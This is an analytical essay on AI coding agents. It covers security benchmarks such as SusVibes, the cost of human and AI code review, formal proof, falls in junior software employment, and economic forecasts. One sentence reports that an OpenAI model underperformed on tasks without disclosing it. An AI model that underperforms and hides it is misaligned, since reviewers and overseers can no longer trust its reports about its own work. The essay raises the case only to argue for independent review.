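Leaks often start with code that works. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a test called SusVibes to measure how often agents write code that works but is insecure. They collected past security fixes from open-source Python projects, went back to the version before each fix, removed the whole feature and asked an agent to write it again. The request describes the feature without mentioning the security risk. The project's ordinary tests check whether the new code works, and hidden tests based on the original fix check whether the old flaw is back.

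One task is to write a function that checks passwords. The agent's version returned immediately when an account had no usable password and took longer otherwise. It gave the right answer every time, but an attacker could measure the delay and work out which usernames exist.

In the original study of 186 tasks, the agent that most often wrote working code, running Claude Sonnet 4, did so for 57% of tasks. Its code was both working and secure for 11.8%. Warnings helped little. When the researchers named the type of flaw to avoid, the secure share rose to 15.1%. When the agent first had to identify likely flaws itself, the secure share rose to 14.5%, but the working share fell to 50%.

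Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* tracks newer models on an extended 200-task version. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) adds the September results. Endor sells security tools for AI-written code.

| Model and month of test | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, February 2026 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
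| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

Between April and September, the best score for working code hardly moved, while the best score for secure code rose by more than half. So this part of reliability can improve without much gain in basic ability, though Endor's rules on cheating may have affected the comparison. Endor removes solutions that a model seems to have memorised from the published fix. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports that this lowered Claude Opus 5's secure score from 46.4% to 32.4%. The lower figure is a better guide to how the model would perform on a company's private code, which has no published fix to memorise.

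These results show that passing tests is poor evidence of security on tasks where a security mistake is easy to make. They don't mean that 57% of an agent's ordinary changes are insecure. Each task is in the test because a human programmer once got it wrong, so the original programmers would score zero. The discount fix may carry no such risk. *SecureVibeBench* (2026), a separate test with 105 tasks in C and C++, found similar results with older models. The best agent produced code that was both correct and secure 23.8% of the time.

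Haynes argues that checking an agent's patches can cost far more than generating them. Fable 5.1 produced 156 working patches, 67 of them secure, in a run that cost $672 in computing. Someone would have to check all 156 to find the secure ones. At half an hour per patch and $100 an hour, that review would cost $7,800, more than ten times as much as the computing.

The cost of a review should be compared with the cost of the flaws it prevents, not with computing costs. Each review costs $50, and 57% of the patches are insecure. If a reviewer catches 60% of the flaws, review pays for itself when a flaw would cost the company more than about $146. If the reviewer catches only 10%, which is possible for something as subtle as a timing leak, that threshold rises to about $880. Review is worth it on security-sensitive code in either case. The main question is whether there are enough people who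 can do it.

### Can AI review AI's code?

When human reviewers are scarce, another model could review the code. Models seem to do much better on security when it is the assigned task. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), a test of finding and patching security bugs, had a top score of 80% in early November, and GPT-6 Luna scored 76% at a cost of 13 cents per test. The tasks differ from those in SusVibes, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a separate security pass could plausibly catch flaws that the coding agent left. At that price, it would need to catch very few to pay for itself.

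Measured catch rates for general AI review vary widely. Osmani cites one benchmark in which the review tool Greptile caught 82% of bugs and its competitor CodeRabbit caught 44%, but Greptile raised more false alarms. In another benchmark, from early 2026, about half of CodeRabbit's findings were correct. Anthropic reports that its engineers mark fewer than 1% of its review tool's findings as wrong, but that figure doesn't measure how many bugs the tool misses. Several of these numbers come from companies that sell the tools.

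One engineer's experiment, described by Osmani, casts doubt on the higher catch rates. The engineer ran four review tools on 146 real pull requests. The tools flagged 617 different places in the code, of which 93.4% were flagged by only one tool and none by all four. Osmani concludes that the tools complement each other and recommends running two different ones on important code.

The overlap may also be small because the tools miss many bugs, since four thorough reviewers would have agreed more often. If two tools each caught 82% of bugs independently, both would catch about two thirds of them. If all four tools looked for the same bugs equally well, an overlap this small would mean that each found only about 4% of them. The true figure is probably higher, since the tools specialise and may flag the same bug on different lines. Many of the flags may also have been trivial or wrong.

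Whether a person still needs to review the code also depends on how much her catches overlap with the AI's. In the earlier example, 2% of changes contain a fault that costs $20,000. An AI reviewer that catches 40% of these faults prevents an average of $160 in losses per change, for a few dollars. If the human reviewer's catches are independent of the AI's, she catches 60% of the faults it misses. That prevents another $144, which justifies the $100 her review costs. But if she would have caught every fault the AI catches, her review catches only another 20% of the faults, worth $80, and the company should drop it. To decide, a company needs to know which faults each reviewer finds as well as how many.

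The same applies to blind spots shared by the model that writes the code and the model that reviews it. Haynes notes that the secure share of working code was within 1.4 points for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which come from different developers, and suspects that the cause is the problem itself rather than either model. But similar rates don't prove that the models fail on the same tasks, and Compagna lists three tasks that only Fable 5.1 solved securely. Comparing the lists of tasks each model failed would be more informative. If the lists barely overlap, each model could usefully review the other's code.

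In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some tasks without disclosing it. A reviewer, human or AI, therefore can't rely on an agent's own account of how well it did.

On present evidence, AI review is cheap enough to run on almost everything, but its low cost doesn't justify removing human reviewers from payment code. Osmani takes a similar view. He has Claude Code or Codex sort incoming pull requests by risk, spends a few minutes on those labeled safe, and reads the dangerous ones carefully. He doesn't merge anything on the tools' approval alone. This saves time only if the sorting is right, and a fault in a change labeled safe will get a few minutes of attention at most.

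### Mathematical proof

A proof is another way to avoid shared blind spots. An engineer or an agent states a property in a formal language, for example that no sequence of page reloads can take off more than the value of the discount code. An agent then tries to prove that the program has this property, and a small, well-understood checker verifies every step. The agent's reliability doesn't matter, because the checker rejects faulty proofs. Unlike a test, a proof covers every possible input, including those nobody thought of, such as the browser's back button.

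*Beyond Code* (Burns, Elbaum and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop of software researchers, proposes using automated proof to replace quality checks that people can no longer do by hand as fast as agents produce code. The proposal is mainly a research programme, which includes new models that would write code and its proof together. Some tools already exist. Brooker lists several from Amazon's cloud business, such as Strata, which lets agents reason formally about code, and Cedar, an access-rule language that prevents whole classes of mistakes. Neither source measures how many defects these tools prevent or how much human time they take, so the cost rule can't yet be applied to them with real numbers.

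With a proof, people have to state what the code should do instead of reading it, which is worthwhile for a compiler. Haynes describes a SusVibes task in which a compiler must copy data into a list before it records the list's new length. If those two steps are reversed, every ordinary test still passes, but an attacker can write past the end of the list. A proof can guarantee that no program writes past the end of a list, and that requirement is short and rarely changes.

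Formal proof is less worthwhile for much of an entry-level engineer's work. Burns and colleagues note that natural language fails to capture much of what people want, before any code exists. If an online shop hasn't decided whether a discount should remain after the page reloads, an agent can prove that it always does or that it never does, and either proof will pass the check.

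## What has happened to entry-level software jobs

Most of the checks that a person must do require an experienced engineer, and experienced engineers start out as juniors. US companies now employ fewer young people in jobs AI can help with, including software development. Economists mostly agree on this decline but disagree about how much of it AI has caused.

### What the payroll records show

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for other firms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, roughly the share of a job's tasks that a language model could help someone finish in half the time.

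Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (89 instead of 110 for every 100 employed in 2022). About half of this shortfall comes from job losses in the exposed occupations and half from growth in the others. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

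Firms did this by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more. The rate at which young workers left exposed jobs actually fell.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, updated on 21 October 2026, shows large declines in employment among software developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups and growth among everyone older. The first version of the *Canaries* paper reported a fall of nearly 20% for the youngest developers between late 2022 and July 2025.

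ADP's clients aren't typical of the economy. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was 13 percentage points in the ADP data but only two in a large Census Bureau survey. In professional, information and financial services, the group that includes software companies, the gaps were much closer, at 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. The 19% figure may therefore be too large for young Americans in general but roughly right for software.

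*AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) found that overall employment in programming-heavy jobs was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than before ChatGPT. The estimate uses a national household survey with data to at least November 2025 and accounts for slower growth in the industries where programmers work.

The evidence on pay is conflicting. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salaries between more and less exposed jobs. But IESE's *How AI is depressing wages and job mobility* (2025, updated October 2026) reports falling wages in the most exposed industries, especially for juniors. The ADP figures leave out bonuses and shares, which make up much of some programmers' pay.

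### Firms that adopted AI

Anything else that hurt exposed occupations after 2022 could also produce these results. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) therefore compares firms that adopted generative AI with firms that did not. It uses LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements from about 281,000 US firms, with data to March 2025. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm had ever advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work, as 10,433 had.

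Junior employment followed much the same path at firms that adopted AI and at other firms until the end of 2022. Over the next six quarters, it fell by about 9% at adopters relative to other firms, while senior employment continued on its earlier trend. Comparing juniors with seniors inside the same firm gives about the same figure. This rules out any shock that hit an adopting firm's whole workforce equally, and any that hit all juniors in its industry equally. It doesn't rule out a shock that hit juniors only at the kind of firm that adopts AI. Adopters are larger than other firms, averaging 546 employees compared with 108, and more of their juniors work in highly exposed jobs (47% compared with 22%).

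The paper also reports that junior hiring at adopters fell by about 80%, which looks too high. Adopters hired four fewer juniors per quarter, and the paper compares this with an average of five, which appears to cover all firms. Adopters hire about 30 people per quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so the fall is probably closer to 25%.

However, a Danish study by the economists Humlum and Vestergaard found that the same weakness among young workers in exposed jobs was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). If AI were taking the work, firms that promote it should have cut back more. One possible explanation is that encouraging employees to use a chatbot changes much less than hiring someone to rebuild the firm's work around AI. Danish employers may also have adjusted differently from American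 ones.

### Most of the fall came before coding agents

The main coding agents came out in the first half of 2025. By July, the shortfall among young workers was already 15%, about four fifths of its present size, and Hosseini and Lichtinger's data end in March. Both studies therefore provide little evidence about coding agents. They mostly cover the period of chatbots and autocomplete, and their results also reflect whatever else was happening to young workers.

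The fall at adopting firms began in the first quarter of 2023, weeks after ChatGPT appeared and before it could do much of a junior's job. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring in anticipation, because it is cheaper not to hire someone than to dismiss them two years later. They can't test this directly. If they're right, firms that expected too much of AI may start hiring juniors again. The Stanford dashboard, however, attributes the declines before 2024 mostly to causes other than AI.

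### Interest rates, over-hiring, taxes and offshoring

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Higher rates make firms cut spending that pays off slowly, such as training junior engineers. SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, describes two papers in which hiring in occupations exposed to AI started to fall after the rate rise but before ChatGPT.

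Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several such explanations by comparing occupations that were otherwise alike. The table shows the gap in employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, from November 2022 to June 2026.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
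| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points, which could be chance |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap, which kept widening after rates had peaked. But the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from the years before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how rates affect software firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger provide some independent evidence that rates matter little, since firms that adopted AI had not cut junior jobs more than other firms after earlier rate rises.

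Controlling for education halves the gap, and the data fit two explanations. Something besides AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. Or AI may be best at exactly what universities teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect.

The role of remote work is also disputed. It may make juniors less attractive to hire because they learn less when they rarely see their colleagues. *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand* (Cerina, Nobili and Rosso, 2026) found that advertisements for junior jobs in exposed occupations fell more than those for senior jobs. But the gap began to open in 2021–22, and differences in remote work accounted for the change that a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute to ChatGPT.

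Over-hiring can explain part of the fall. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, and by mid-2020 young people's employment in them had risen 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs. It has since fallen 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the boom by late 2022, but a correction for over-hiring alone wouldn't explain the other 17.

To check whether a slump in technology hiring was responsible, Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed computer occupations, and then technology firms, and found about the same gap in what remained. This is good evidence that a technology slump didn't cause the fall among young customer-service workers. But because the test leaves out young programmers, it can't show how much the slump contributed to the fall among them.

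The same applies to the tax rule. From 2022, US companies had to spread the cost of developing software over at least five years instead of deducting it at once. A start-up that earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers' wages could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, so it owed about $189,000 in tax despite making no profit. This gave companies a strong reason to hire fewer programmers. The rule could easily have been an important cause in 2023, but it is unlikely to be the main one now, because Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work in July 2025 and young developers' employment was still well down in October 2026.

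Offshoring is the hardest of these causes to exclude. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in occupations that people can't do remotely, but programming is among the easiest jobs to do remotely, and US payroll records can't show that a firm hired someone in Poland instead. The growth in jobs for older developers is some evidence against both offshoring and the tax rule, since each should affect them too, but it isn't decisive because firms tend to cut hiring rather than existing staff.

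A general hiring slowdown can look as if it targets young workers. Suppose everyone enters an AI-exposed occupation at 22 and firms cut all hiring by a fifth. Each new year-group is a fifth smaller, and after three and a half years the number of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by 17.5%. The number in their forties barely changes, because those people were hired long ago. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports this kind of objection to the early estimates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where the objection is weaker.

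Past recessions give the objection some support. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) used government records to the end of 2025 to compare young workers with older ones, both in exposed industries and in others. Young workers in exposed industries had fallen behind by about 16%. The same calculation gives between 15% and 18% for the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before generative AI. In those recessions, though, exposed industries also shed older workers, which they don't appear to have done this time. A household survey to September 2026 gave a shortfall of about 12% by one method and a statistically insignificant 2% by another. Meng and Chen conclude that young people probably have less access to these jobs, but that such data can't establish whether AI is the reason.

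AI has probably reduced junior hiring in software somewhat, since the gap has outlasted the interest-rate rises and the post-pandemic hiring correction. No study yet isolates the effect of coding agents on young programmers.

### How an agent that needs checking can still replace juniors' work

Agents could reduce junior hiring even if they are too unreliable to work alone, because companies don't let juniors work alone either. A senior engineer reviews the code whether a junior or an agent wrote it, so an agent only has to produce code worth reviewing.

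Suppose the online shop has four juniors. Each spends three days a week on small, defined changes and two on work the agent can't take over, such as finding out what the marketing department meant or helping support staff with a confused customer. Once the agent takes over the small changes, eight days of work a week remain, which two people can cover. When two of the juniors move to other jobs, the shop doesn't replace them. Half of the entry-level jobs have then gone, even though the shop dismissed nobody, seniors still review every change, and the agent couldn't do all of any one junior's job.

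The agent can even be worse than the junior engineers. In another invented example, senior engineers can spare 20 hours a week for review. A junior's change takes an hour to review, and an agent's takes an hour and a half because it has more faults. The juniors cost the company $8,000 a week in wages, and the agent costs almost nothing.

| | Finished changes a week | Gain if each is worth $1,000 | Gain if each is worth $2,000 |
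|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors write the code | 20 | $12,000 | $32,000 |
| The agent writes the code | 13.3 | $13,300 | $26,700 |

When a change is worth less than $1,200, the shop does better with the agent, even though it finishes a third fewer changes that way. Above $1,200, it does better with juniors, because their code takes less of the seniors' time. So agents' unreliability protects junior jobs mainly where the work is valuable and reviewers are scarce, and least on the minor tasks that firms have traditionally given to beginners.

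Some direct evidence suggests that firms are taking such tasks away from juniors. Hosseini and Lichtinger had a language model list the tasks in job advertisements from before and after ChatGPT. At firms that had adopted AI, the tasks most exposed to it dropped out of junior advertisements by 15 to 17 percentage points more than the least exposed tasks did, but did not drop out of senior ones. The junior result is only borderline significant and covers all kinds of work. They also found no sign of senior tasks moving into junior advertisements, as would happen if AI let beginners take on harder work.

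None of this favours the reliability view over the view that agents lack ability. In the first example, the two juniors kept their jobs because the agent couldn't do part of the work. In the second, the juniors' advantage was that their code had fewer faults.

### Why firms might want more juniors

Cheaper software could also create jobs. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that automation has repeatedly made software cheaper and better, increasing demand so much that the number of developers rose.

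Whether this happens depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose agents halve both the labour needed for each piece of software and its price. If a 1% fall in price raises sales by about 1.5%, sales rise to 2.8 times their old level and firms need 41% more labour (2^1.5 ÷ 2). If the same fall raises sales by only 0.5%, firms need 29% less labour (2^0.5 ÷ 2). Crane and Soto think the larger response is more likely in the long run, since businesses need time to invent products that cheap programming makes possible.

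There are early signs of this in research cited by Meng and Chen, where firms that adopted GitHub Copilot later hired more entry-level software engineers. But the argument requires finished software to become cheaper, and so far agents have mostly made code cheaper. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, finished work rose by only about 14%, with no significant change in the number of engineers. As long as review limits output, software prices won't fall by half.

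The review bottleneck is itself a reason to train juniors. Suppose a junior takes up 200 hours of senior engineers' time over two years, net of the value of her code, and can then review other people's changes for ten hours a week. Her reviewing makes up for those hours in 20 weeks, so a company that can't find reviewers should want to train several juniors.

The new developer may leave once the shop has trained her. If a rival hires her on the day she finishes, the shop loses the 200 hours it spent on training, and the rival gains a reviewer it didn't have to train. Each firm would rather hire someone another firm has trained, which works only while enough other firms are still training. Employment has risen among older developers and fallen among the youngest, as we would expect if many firms are now making this choice, though there are other possible explanations. Firms that expect AI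 to take over review within a few years have even less reason to train anyone.

### Where the next reviewers will come from

People learn to judge code largely by making mistakes. A junior writes the discount fix, a senior asks what happens when the customer presses the back button, and the junior looks for that problem in all the code she reads afterwards. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish such knowledge, gained through practice and mentoring, from knowledge that people can write down and teach. Employment of experienced workers has grown faster in occupations that depend more on knowledge gained through practice. If AI makes that knowledge more valuable while removing the jobs in which people acquire it, the shortage of reviewers will get worse.

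Keeping the juniors but giving them agents may not solve the problem. In Anthropic's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar Python library, and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which is similar to reviewing code. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time either. Participants who asked it to explain things learned much more than those who had it write the code.

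This was one short session with a chat assistant, so it can't show what a year of working with agents does to a beginner. But it suggests that firms could choose tasks for juniors partly by what the tasks teach. For instance, a junior could review an agent's change before the senior does, and then the two could compare comments. The senior has to read the change anyway, so the lesson adds only the few minutes they spend discussing it.

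Fewer people are now preparing for these jobs. *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Business Standard, October 2026) reports that undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% that autumn, according to the National Student Clearinghouse. Over two years, enrolment fell by 18% in undergraduate programmes and 27% in graduate programmes. Until recently the subject was among the fastest-growing in US higher education, so a lack of graduates can't explain why firms employed fewer young programmers from 2023 to 2025.

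The 12% fall in student numbers may reduce the number of graduates sooner than the length of a degree suggests. If the four undergraduate years were about the same size and only the first-year intake shrank, that intake would have had to fall by nearly half to reduce the total by 12%. More likely, students already on these courses are switching to other subjects, and some of them would have graduated in 2027 or 2028. From then on, a fall in the number of young programmers could mean either that firms want fewer or that fewer are applying, and payroll records alone won't be enough to tell which.

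## What each view implies for forecasts of job automation

Most forecasts of demand for programmers start from how much faster AI makes the work. That number is easy to overestimate because writing code is only part of the job.

Suppose a software team spends 40% of its hours on coding, 20% on review and 40% on everything else, such as deciding what to build. If an agent makes coding ten times faster, work that used to take 100 hours takes 64, so the team finishes 56% more in the same time. If each review also takes 50% longer, the same work takes 74 hours and the gain falls to 35%. Computer engineers call this kind of calculation Amdahl's law.

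| What changes | Hours for the same work | Extra output |
|---|---|---|
| Coding is ten times faster | 64 | 56% |
| Coding is ten times faster, review takes half as long again | 74 | 35% |
| Coding is twenty times faster, review takes half as long again | 72 | 39% |
| Coding is ten times faster, review takes 35% longer | 71 | 41% |
| Coding is ten times faster, nobody reviews | 44 | 127% |

Once coding takes only four of the 74 hours, doubling its speed again saves two hours, while cutting review time by a tenth saves three.

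The shares are invented, and the calculation assumes that every change goes through every stage, that nobody waits for anybody else, and that people can switch between stages. The last assumption matters most. If the people who used to write code couldn't review it, and reviewers had no more hours than before, the longer reviews would cut finished work by a third, no matter how fast the agent was.

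The three views differ on how much review is needed and how much of the coding agents can do. On the reliability view, the gain depends mainly on review hours, which will stay high until agents make fewer mistakes. People who think companies are too cautious would say that many of those hours are already unnecessary. On the lack-of-ability view, agents can't do all of the coding. If an agent can do only half, and review takes no longer than before, the work takes 82 hours and the gain is 22%.

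### When one weak step spoils the product

Adding up hours counts a badly done step only as extra time. In the O-ring theory, which the economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1993, a product's value depends on the quality of all its steps multiplied together. The theory is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, and Imas explains it for a general audience in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* If a product takes ten steps, it is worth 90% of its full value when each step is done at 99% quality, but only 60% at 95% quality.

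Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over some of the tasks, she can spend longer on the rest and do them better. In the version Imas describes, the quality of a task rises in proportion to the time she spends on it. If the job has *n* tasks, a machine takes over *k* of them, and the machine's quality is *θ* times what hers used to be, then

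output compared with before = *θ*^*k* × (*n*/(*n* − *k*))^(*n* − *k*)

Suppose a junior engineer's job has five equal tasks, and output is the product of how well each one is done. An agent does each task 80% as well as she does. If the agent takes over four tasks, she has five times as long for the fifth, and output roughly doubles (0.8⁴ × 5 = 2.05). If the agent takes over the fifth as well, output falls to about a third of its original level (0.8⁵ = 0.33). The company therefore has a strong reason to automate four of the tasks and keep her for the fifth.

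The result depends on quality continuing to rise as the engineer spends more time on a task. An engineer who spends five times as long asking the marketing department what it meant probably won't get an answer five times as good. If the extra time adds nothing, the company will want her to do this one remaining task for five times as many changes. Whether her colleagues keep their jobs then depends on whether the company wants that many changes.

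Multiplying the steps' success rates also assumes that any mistake ruins the whole product, so the theory fits rare, serious faults better than everyday ones. In software, tests and review usually catch a mistake before customers see it, so the result is some rework.

Imas adds that firms have the most to gain from automating the last task in a job, because they save the whole salary only when every task is automated. Jobs with few tasks are therefore at greater risk. This should worry junior engineers more than senior ones, whose jobs usually include more kinds of work. A reader's comment under the essay concludes that people in jobs with few tasks will become steadily more valuable until their employers suddenly stop needing them.

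*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) also gives reasons to expect jumps. It finds that AI tends to do neighbouring steps in a chain, and its model implies that better AI raises productivity unevenly. In a hypothetical case, if an agent gets each of five steps right 80% of the time, only 33% of unattended chains come out right, so someone has to check along the way. At 95% per step, 77% come out right, and one check at the end may be enough.

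Gans adds in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that the remaining work may require more expertise or less. He cites research by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson in which automating an occupation's easier tasks makes it harder to enter, so pay can rise while employment falls. If agents took over small, well-defined fixes in software engineering, the remaining jobs might pay better, but fewer beginners would qualify for them.

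### Bottlenecks in the whole economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply similar reasoning to economic growth. Their key assumption is that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is well below one, so plenty of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of costs, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

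(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

where *σ* is the elasticity. Software is about 2% of US GDP. With an elasticity of a half, unlimited free software would add only about 2% to GDP. The software industry could therefore change completely without leaving much trace in growth figures.

Automating all the cognitive work that people do, about a third of GDP, raises output by a little under 20% at the elasticity Jones and Tonetti prefer, 0.3. Output rises by 50% at an elasticity of 0.5 and more than triples at 0.75. A forecast built this way depends heavily on the elasticity, which economists find hard to measure.

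By the same formula, unlimited free code would raise the software team's output by only 19% if coding is 40% of costs and the elasticity is the 0.25 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimated for GitHub developers. The ceiling under Amdahl's law is higher, at 67%, because that calculation moves people who used to write code to other work. Retraining coders as reviewers would therefore raise output much more than a faster agent would.

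In this model the constraint disappears only when machines can do every essential task. Jones and Tonetti simulate a future in which machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth becomes explosive, with incomes heading to infinity before 2060, if machines can eventually do everything, but not if people must always do some essential tasks. In their other simulation, which continues the broader historical pattern, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than on the old trend. The history behind both simulations is partly guesswork, since Jones and Tonetti estimated which tasks had been automated by asking ChatGPT.

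Critics mostly dispute how soon the bottlenecks will disappear. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts annual growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, because its author expects automation to come earlier. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. For software, the question is whether human review will be automated next or will be among the last tasks automated.

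### When checking costs more than the work

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build their model around verification. The cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and knowledge accumulate, but the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. They point out that AI first became popular for chat, pictures and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds.

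As agents take on longer tasks, more of their work becomes cheap to produce but too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Runaway Risk Zone" because firms may find it profitable to use unverified work.

Suppose an agent makes a change for $2, and a $100 review would catch every fault in it. Without review, the average change does $300 of damage, of which the company bears $50 and its customers bear the rest. Each change then costs the company $52 without review and $102 with it. The company will skip the review, even though this raises the combined cost to the company and its customers from $102 to $302. If the law made the company pay for all the damage, it would keep the reviewer.

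Unreliability may not protect jobs. In the example, the reviewer loses her work even though the agent still makes expensive mistakes. Catalini and colleagues also expect checking to become more expensive as the loss of junior jobs leaves fewer future reviewers.

Their key assumption is that people can't reduce the effort of checking work as fast as AI reduces the effort of producing it. They doubt that AI reviewers will solve this, because models share blind spots, and the Google test of easy questions gives them some support. But the assumption fails where a team can check a lot of code automatically, as with the rewritten payment page, because checking the agent's work then takes little effort too.

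### Forecasts of job losses

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). In that warning, he did not specify how reliable AI would have to be first.

*Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Amodei's position then moved back and forth. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he suggested that if AI automated 90% of a job, people would do the other 10% and become about ten times as productive. In June he said that lasting job losses might be inherent in the technology. In November, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) reported his warning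 that AI could replace growing numbers of entry-level workers within five years. The latest date for the forecast has therefore moved from May 2030 to November 2031. The report's opening also no longer says "half", though that may be the reporter's wording.

The May 2026 version applies Amdahl's law but leaves out the time spent checking. If checking the automated 90% took as long as doing the remaining 10%, people would be five times as productive instead of ten times. Employment would then fall unless customers wanted at least five times as much output.

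The original figures also fit together poorly at the upper end. Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, so reaching 10% would mean another 5.8% of the workforce out of work. If that came entirely from losing half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and nobody found another job, those jobs would have to make up nearly 12% of the workforce. That is possible, but 20% unemployment would require them to make up about 32%. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* puts knowledge workers of every level at 62% of workers, so about half of them would have to be entry-level. For unemployment to reach 20%, many experienced people would have to lose their jobs too.

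Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market. According to Lichtenberg, McCrory found that unemployment had not risen more among people whose tasks Claude often automates, and he gave the need for human oversight as one reason. This is compatible with the fall in young developers' employment, because a graduate who can't get a software job and takes a different one isn't counted as unemployed.

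At the other extreme, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI would transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting organisations to change how they work, and they expect the last to be slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Reliability is therefore one of their main reasons for expecting delay, and both worked on the Princeton reliability study in 2026. They also predict that more and more of people's work will consist of controlling AI, which fits the shift from coding to review at the firms Chen and Stratton studied. The rapid adoption of coding agents fits a timescale of decades less well, although the effect on finished software has been modest so far.

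*AI's Reliability Gap* goes further, arguing that AI will probably stay unreliable well into the future because each gain in accuracy has required exponentially more computing power, and money and electricity may soon limit the supply. The essay concedes that nobody can argue this with much confidence. METR's trend suggests otherwise. If the current pace continues, AI would go from 80% to 99% reliability on a task of fixed size in about 16 months.

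The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster change. In its scenario "AI 2027", published in April 2025, AI overtakes the best human coders in March 2027 and then speeds up its own development. The timeline forecast behind the scenario used the length of tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. An 80% success rate may be enough for research code, which a laboratory can test and throw away. A company that needs 99% reliability on the same tasks would have to wait until roughly the middle of 2028, if the 16-month estimate is right. In December 2025 the group delayed its forecast date for fully automated coding by several years, and in spring 2026 it moved the date part of the way back toward the original.

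The latest evidence favours the earlier dates. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses METR's November investigation of Anthropic in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, where AI builds better AI). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz puts this several months ahead of the "AI 2027" timeline.

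METR also found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, which counts against the weak-link models, at least inside an AI laboratory. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. An AI laboratory is also unusual because it can measure many of its results automatically and few customers use its unfinished experiments. Review might therefore limit an online shop long after it had stopped limiting Anthropic.

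### What a forecast has to assume about checking

Anthropic's economists distinguish these disagreements more clearly than the headline forecasts do. Their September 2026 model has separate inputs for what AI can do, how widely people use it and how much it does by itself. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives the model's results for three scenarios.

| Scenario for 2030 | Share of tasks that use AI | Extra GDP | Unemployment |
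|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% | Little changed |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% | 4.6% |
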